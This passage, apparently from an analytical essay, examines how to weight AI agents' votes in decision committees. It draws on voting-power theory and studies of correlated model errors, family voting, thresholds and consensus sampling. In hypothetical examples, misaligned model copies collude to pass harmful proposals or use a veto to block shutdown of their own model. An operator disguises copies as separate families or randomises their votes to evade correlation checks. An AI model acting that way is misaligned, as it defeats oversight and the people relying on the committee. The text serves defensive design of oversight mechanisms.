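so the square-root law still holds, with a larger constant. Above it, the margin is proportional to N. In a group of 10,000, the expected margin is about 80 for independent voters, 113 at β = 0.5 and 252 at β = 0.9, but about 5,000 at β = 1.1. Exactly at the threshold it grows as N^(3/4), according to Kirsch and Langner (2012), *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*.

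AI agents that read one another's answers before voting resemble this second model, in which a large margin may come from imitation. Under Kirsch's theorem, such a group still gets a large weight, because the weight depends on the size of the margin, not on what caused it.

The theorem also depends on the groups being independent. Kirsch and Langner find that if one bias affects every group, any set of weights is close to the best in large populations, because all the delegates tend to vote the same way. Groups of AI voters trained on similar data may come close to this case.

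Kirsch prefers the square-root law for the long term and does not recommend basing a constitution on measured correlations. His reasons are that correlations can change within a few years and that he considers it more important to protect small countries from large ones than the reverse. Correlations among AI voters could change even faster, since an operator can replace the model in every seat on the same day.

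### Whom an AI seat represents

N in Kirsch's formula is the number of people whose interests count, and the formula takes that number as given. Running five copies of a model does not by itself make N equal to five. If all five copies act for one company, they represent one set of interests, and the company chose how many to run. The company should have the same weight it would have had with a single human delegate.

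The right weight is harder to determine if each copy acts for a different person. The copies may agree because the people want the same thing, or because the model has a leaning that none of them asked for. Kirsch's formula does not distinguish between these causes. Suppose 101 people have independent opinions and each sends a copy to vote. If the copies follow their instructions, the expected margin is 8. If they all ignore their instructions and follow the model's own verdict, it is 101, so the formula would give the group the most weight when it represented its members worst. To avoid this, one would have to calculate the margin from the people's own opinions, or replace some copies with different models and check whether the votes change. Runs of Claude shared errors when predicting American votes, so there is a realistic risk that copies would agree because of the model's leaning.

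Some people might argue that AI systems have interests of their own and should vote on their own behalf. Kirsch's theorem would then support a weight proportional to the number of copies, but only if five identical copies have five times the interests of one, which the mathematics of voting cannot settle. Weighting by the number of copies would also let anyone with enough computers create as many voters as they liked, so it would need a separate limit on copying.

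A committee that approves payments or software changes does not have to resolve any of this, because its AI members are there to judge proposals. Their votes are evidence about those proposals, so a designer has good reason to give a group of copies fewer votes than it has members.

### One vote per model family

The simplest way to weight copies is to give each model family one vote. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested a version of this rule on 17 models from eight families. The models answered questions about images from three test sets: VQAv2 (20,001 questions), TextVQA (5,000 questions that require reading text in the image) and GQA (12,578 questions that require reasoning about objects and their relations). Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family. On VQAv2, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

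In the ordinary vote, each model's weight was the logarithm of its odds of being right. Under family voting, the members of each family first chose an answer by this kind of vote, and the families then voted with weights based on their accuracy. Bugaud also tried two less drastic corrections. One reduced each model's weight according to the size of its family and raised it if the family had an accurate member. The other trained a classifier to choose among the proposed answers, using features such as how many models and families supported each.

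| Accuracy, % | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted vote | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Family vote | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Reduced weight for large families | 86.87 | 86.07 | 64.33 |
| Trained classifier | 87.38 | 86.48 | 66.47 |

Family voting lowered accuracy on two of the three sets. Bugaud emphasises its results on the 1.5% to 6.5% of questions that the best model got right but the ordinary vote got wrong, which the paper calls "Misleading". Family voting scored between 18% and 26% on these. The ordinary vote scored 0%, but only because Bugaud selected questions it got wrong, so no other rule could have done worse. Over all of VQAv2, family voting corrected 375 wrong answers and changed 404 right answers to wrong ones.

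Bugaud states three conditions under which family voting should beat an ordinary vote:

- errors are more strongly correlated within families than between them;
- every family is right more than half the time;
- the families differ in size.

The results do not support this. Family voting did slightly worse on VQAv2, where all three conditions held, and slightly better on GQA, where the second failed. A small example shows why the conditions are insufficient. Suppose five copies always agree and are right 90% of the time, and two unrelated models are each right 60% of the time. In an ordinary majority vote, the copies decide the outcome, so the committee is right 90% of the time. With one equal vote per family, it is right 79% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the copies.

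Pooling a family also loses information when its members make separate mistakes, because a family that splits three to two casts the same vote as a unanimous one. If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. Grouping them into threes, with one vote per group, reduces this to 88%. Bugaud's milder correction avoids some of the loss. It divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, so a family of five counts for about 2.6 members before the adjustment for accuracy. The gains were small (0.2 to 0.3 percentage points) but appeared on all three sets.

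Model families have no obvious boundaries. On a subset of 11 models, Bugaud's family vote scored 86.36% on VQAv2 when all the Qwen models counted as one family, and 86.96% when the Qwen2.5 models were further divided by how they were trained. The case for pooling is strongest for copies of a single model. Li and Hai (2026) studied 28 language models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* and found that repeated runs of one model were almost perfectly correlated. After adjusting for ability and subject, they could not distinguish the effect of belonging to the same family from zero. They recommend measuring the correlation between particular models instead of inferring it from model names.

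### Higher thresholds

A committee can also keep one vote per seat and require more than a simple majority. Li and Hai tested this on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from plausible misconceptions. Each of 28 models voted four times on each of 1,557 items, once at a temperature of 0 and three times at 0.7, for a total of 174,384 votes to approve or reject.

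The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Li and Hai measure a committee's loss by

(share of good items rejected) + κ × (share of bad items approved)

where κ is higher if bad items are more common or approving one is more costly. They prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises. If wrongly releasing a payment costs much more than delaying one, the committee should require more Yes votes.

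Li and Hai chose thresholds using the odd-numbered items and tested them on the even-numbered ones, with committees of three to nine voters and five values of κ. They multiplied the losses by 100.

| How the committee's threshold was set | Average loss on new items |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

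Taking account of costs produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Measuring correlations added a smaller gain of 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), though it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. The test items came from the same four sets used to choose the thresholds, so a committee facing unfamiliar proposals might gain less.

Correlation weakens the protection of a strict rule such as unanimity. If five independent voters each approve 25% of bad proposals, all five approve the same bad proposal about once in a thousand. If they always vote together, all five approve 25%. A unanimous vote can even be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a split vote. Suppose five copies vote independently on good proposals, each approving with probability 0.8, but share a flaw that makes all of them approve 10% of bad proposals and reject the rest. Then only a good proposal can receive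 a four-to-one vote in favour, while a good or a bad one can receive a unanimous Yes.

### Power to act and power to prevent

On a committee of four misaligned copies and five outsiders who are each independently right 90% of the time, a harmful proposal has a 41% chance of passing by simple majority. If the committee requires seven votes, three outsiders must err instead of one, and the chance falls to about 0.9%.

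However, the other voters can no longer reach seven votes without the copies, which makes the copies a veto player. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) defines this as a player without whom no set of others can win. With a threshold of seven, even three copies that always agree have a veto, because there are only six other seats.

James Coleman distinguished in 1971 between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. A member's power to prevent is the share of passing vote patterns in which that member could defeat the motion by switching to No. The power to initiate is the share of failing patterns in which the member could pass the motion by switching to Yes. The next table treats the four copies as one member and gives both measures for outsiders who vote by flipping fair coins. The two columns before these measures use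 outsiders who are right 90% of the time. In the last row, the four copies share one vote, for a total of six votes.

| Votes needed | Harmful proposal passes if copies support it | Good proposal passes if copies oppose it | Copies' power to initiate | Copies' power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
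| 8 of 9 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 of 6, one vote for all copies | 0.009 | 0.919 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The seven-vote threshold and the single shared vote protect equally well against approving harmful proposals, since three outsiders must err under either rule. The shared vote also lets outsiders approve 92% of good proposals when the copies oppose them, so it is the better rule here, provided the designer knows which seats are related.

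How much a veto matters depends on what happens when a motion fails. Blocking a motion to install new software may only cause delay, but blocking a motion to shut down the model that fills four of the committee's seats could be harmful. A designer can instead make the model's permission to operate expire unless seven members vote to renew it. The copies can still block a renewal, but they cannot use their veto to keep the model running.

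If all nine seats hold copies with the same flaw, and the flaw makes every copy support the harmful proposal, the proposal passes under any threshold, including unanimity. Li and Hai prove more generally that as the correlation between voters approaches 1, a committee of fixed size behaves like one voter under every threshold.

A strict threshold helps against a flaw that copies act on inconsistently. If each of nine copies independently supports a harmful proposal with probability 0.6, a unanimity rule lets it through 1% of the time, compared with 73% under simple majority. But at a probability of 0.99, unanimity still lets it through 91% of the time. Unanimity also blocks some good proposals. If each copy independently approves a good proposal with probability 0.95, all nine approve it only 63% of the time.

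### Adding seats by copying

An operator can defeat most voting rules by changing who counts as a voter. Aziz and colleagues study a player who divides its votes among several false identities. In their first example, three players have two votes each and a motion needs all six votes to pass, so each player has a third of the power. If one player splits into two identities with one vote each, all four identities are equally necessary, so that player's two identities together have half the power.

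If the motion needs five votes instead of six, however, the same split lowers the player's share on the Banzhaf measure from a third to a quarter. Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two can at most double a player's share, but can reduce it by a factor that grows with the number of players. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) considers several large players that split at once. Their combined Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes, but the Banzhaf measure has no such limit.

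These gains matter if the members divide money according to their measured power, as Aziz and colleagues intend, but they do not change who controls the decision. In both examples, the player can block any motion but cannot pass one alone, both before the split and afterwards if its two identities vote together. A model's power likewise stays the same if its operator divides a fixed number of votes among more copies.

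Copying becomes dangerous when every new copy gets a vote. In the earlier example, the operator raised its model's power from 0.273 to 0.930 by adding four seats to a committee of nine. Aziz and colleagues prove that determining whether a voter can gain power by splitting its weight is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, show that the problem is probably harder still for two common power measures. Neither result protects a committee that gives every new instance a vote, because the operator can add votes without searching for a way to split existing weight.

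One vote per family removes this incentive but creates one to hide that two voters are related. Suppose the operator of the four copies registers them as two families with two copies each. The committee now has seven votes and needs four, so a harmful proposal passes if as few as two outsiders err. The probability that it passes rises from 0.009 to 0.081. Aziz and colleagues consider false identities almost impossible to detect on an open, anonymous network. A company that runs its own committee is in a better position because it can require suppliers to disclose which base model they used.

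Where disclosure fails, voting records may help identify copies. Bugaud grouped the 17 models by their errors alone and compared the result with their known families. The match scored 0.42 on a scale where chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to assign votes. An operator could also make copies disagree at random on routine proposals, which would lower their measured correlation while they still voted together on the few that mattered.

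### Consensus sampling

Voting rules apply to proposals that already exist. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses an earlier step, in which several models could each write the text or program. Some dangers, such as a carefully planted security flaw, may be impossible to find by inspecting the output, so the method uses the probability that each model would have produced it.

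The method needs two numbers from the user: s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. On each attempt, the algorithm picks a model at random and has it produce an output. It then calculates the probability that every model gives to that output, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

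If the algorithm accepts no output in R attempts, it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The user doesn't need to know which models those are.

For example, four of nine models might be copies that always produce the same flawed program. The other five produce it with probability 0.001 and otherwise all produce the same sound program. With s = 5 and R = 10, the algorithm returns the flawed program 0.4% of the time, returns the sound one 89% of the time and abstains 11% of the time. The copies often propose the flawed program, but the algorithm nearly always rejects it because the other five models almost never write it.

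Now suppose a fifth seat also holds a copy, and the user still sets s to 5. Only four models are safe, so the five lowest probabilities for the flawed program include one from a copy. The algorithm returns the flawed program 89% of the time and never returns the sound one. The theorem still holds, but its limit now exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Setting s to 4 would protect against the flaw again, but the copies could then make the algorithm abstain almost every time, much as they could block motions under a high threshold.

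Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any one of them. This argument does not apply to copies, because a flaw in their shared weights makes them all unsafe. The user therefore has to know how the models are related before choosing s, the number of models assumed to be safe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a later algorithm that also takes this number as an input.

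Unrelated models pose the opposite problem, because they may agree so little that the algorithm often abstains. The example assumed that five safe models would write the same program, but Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. Copies agree almost perfectly, so a user who chose models for their agreement would tend to choose the ones most likely to share a flaw.
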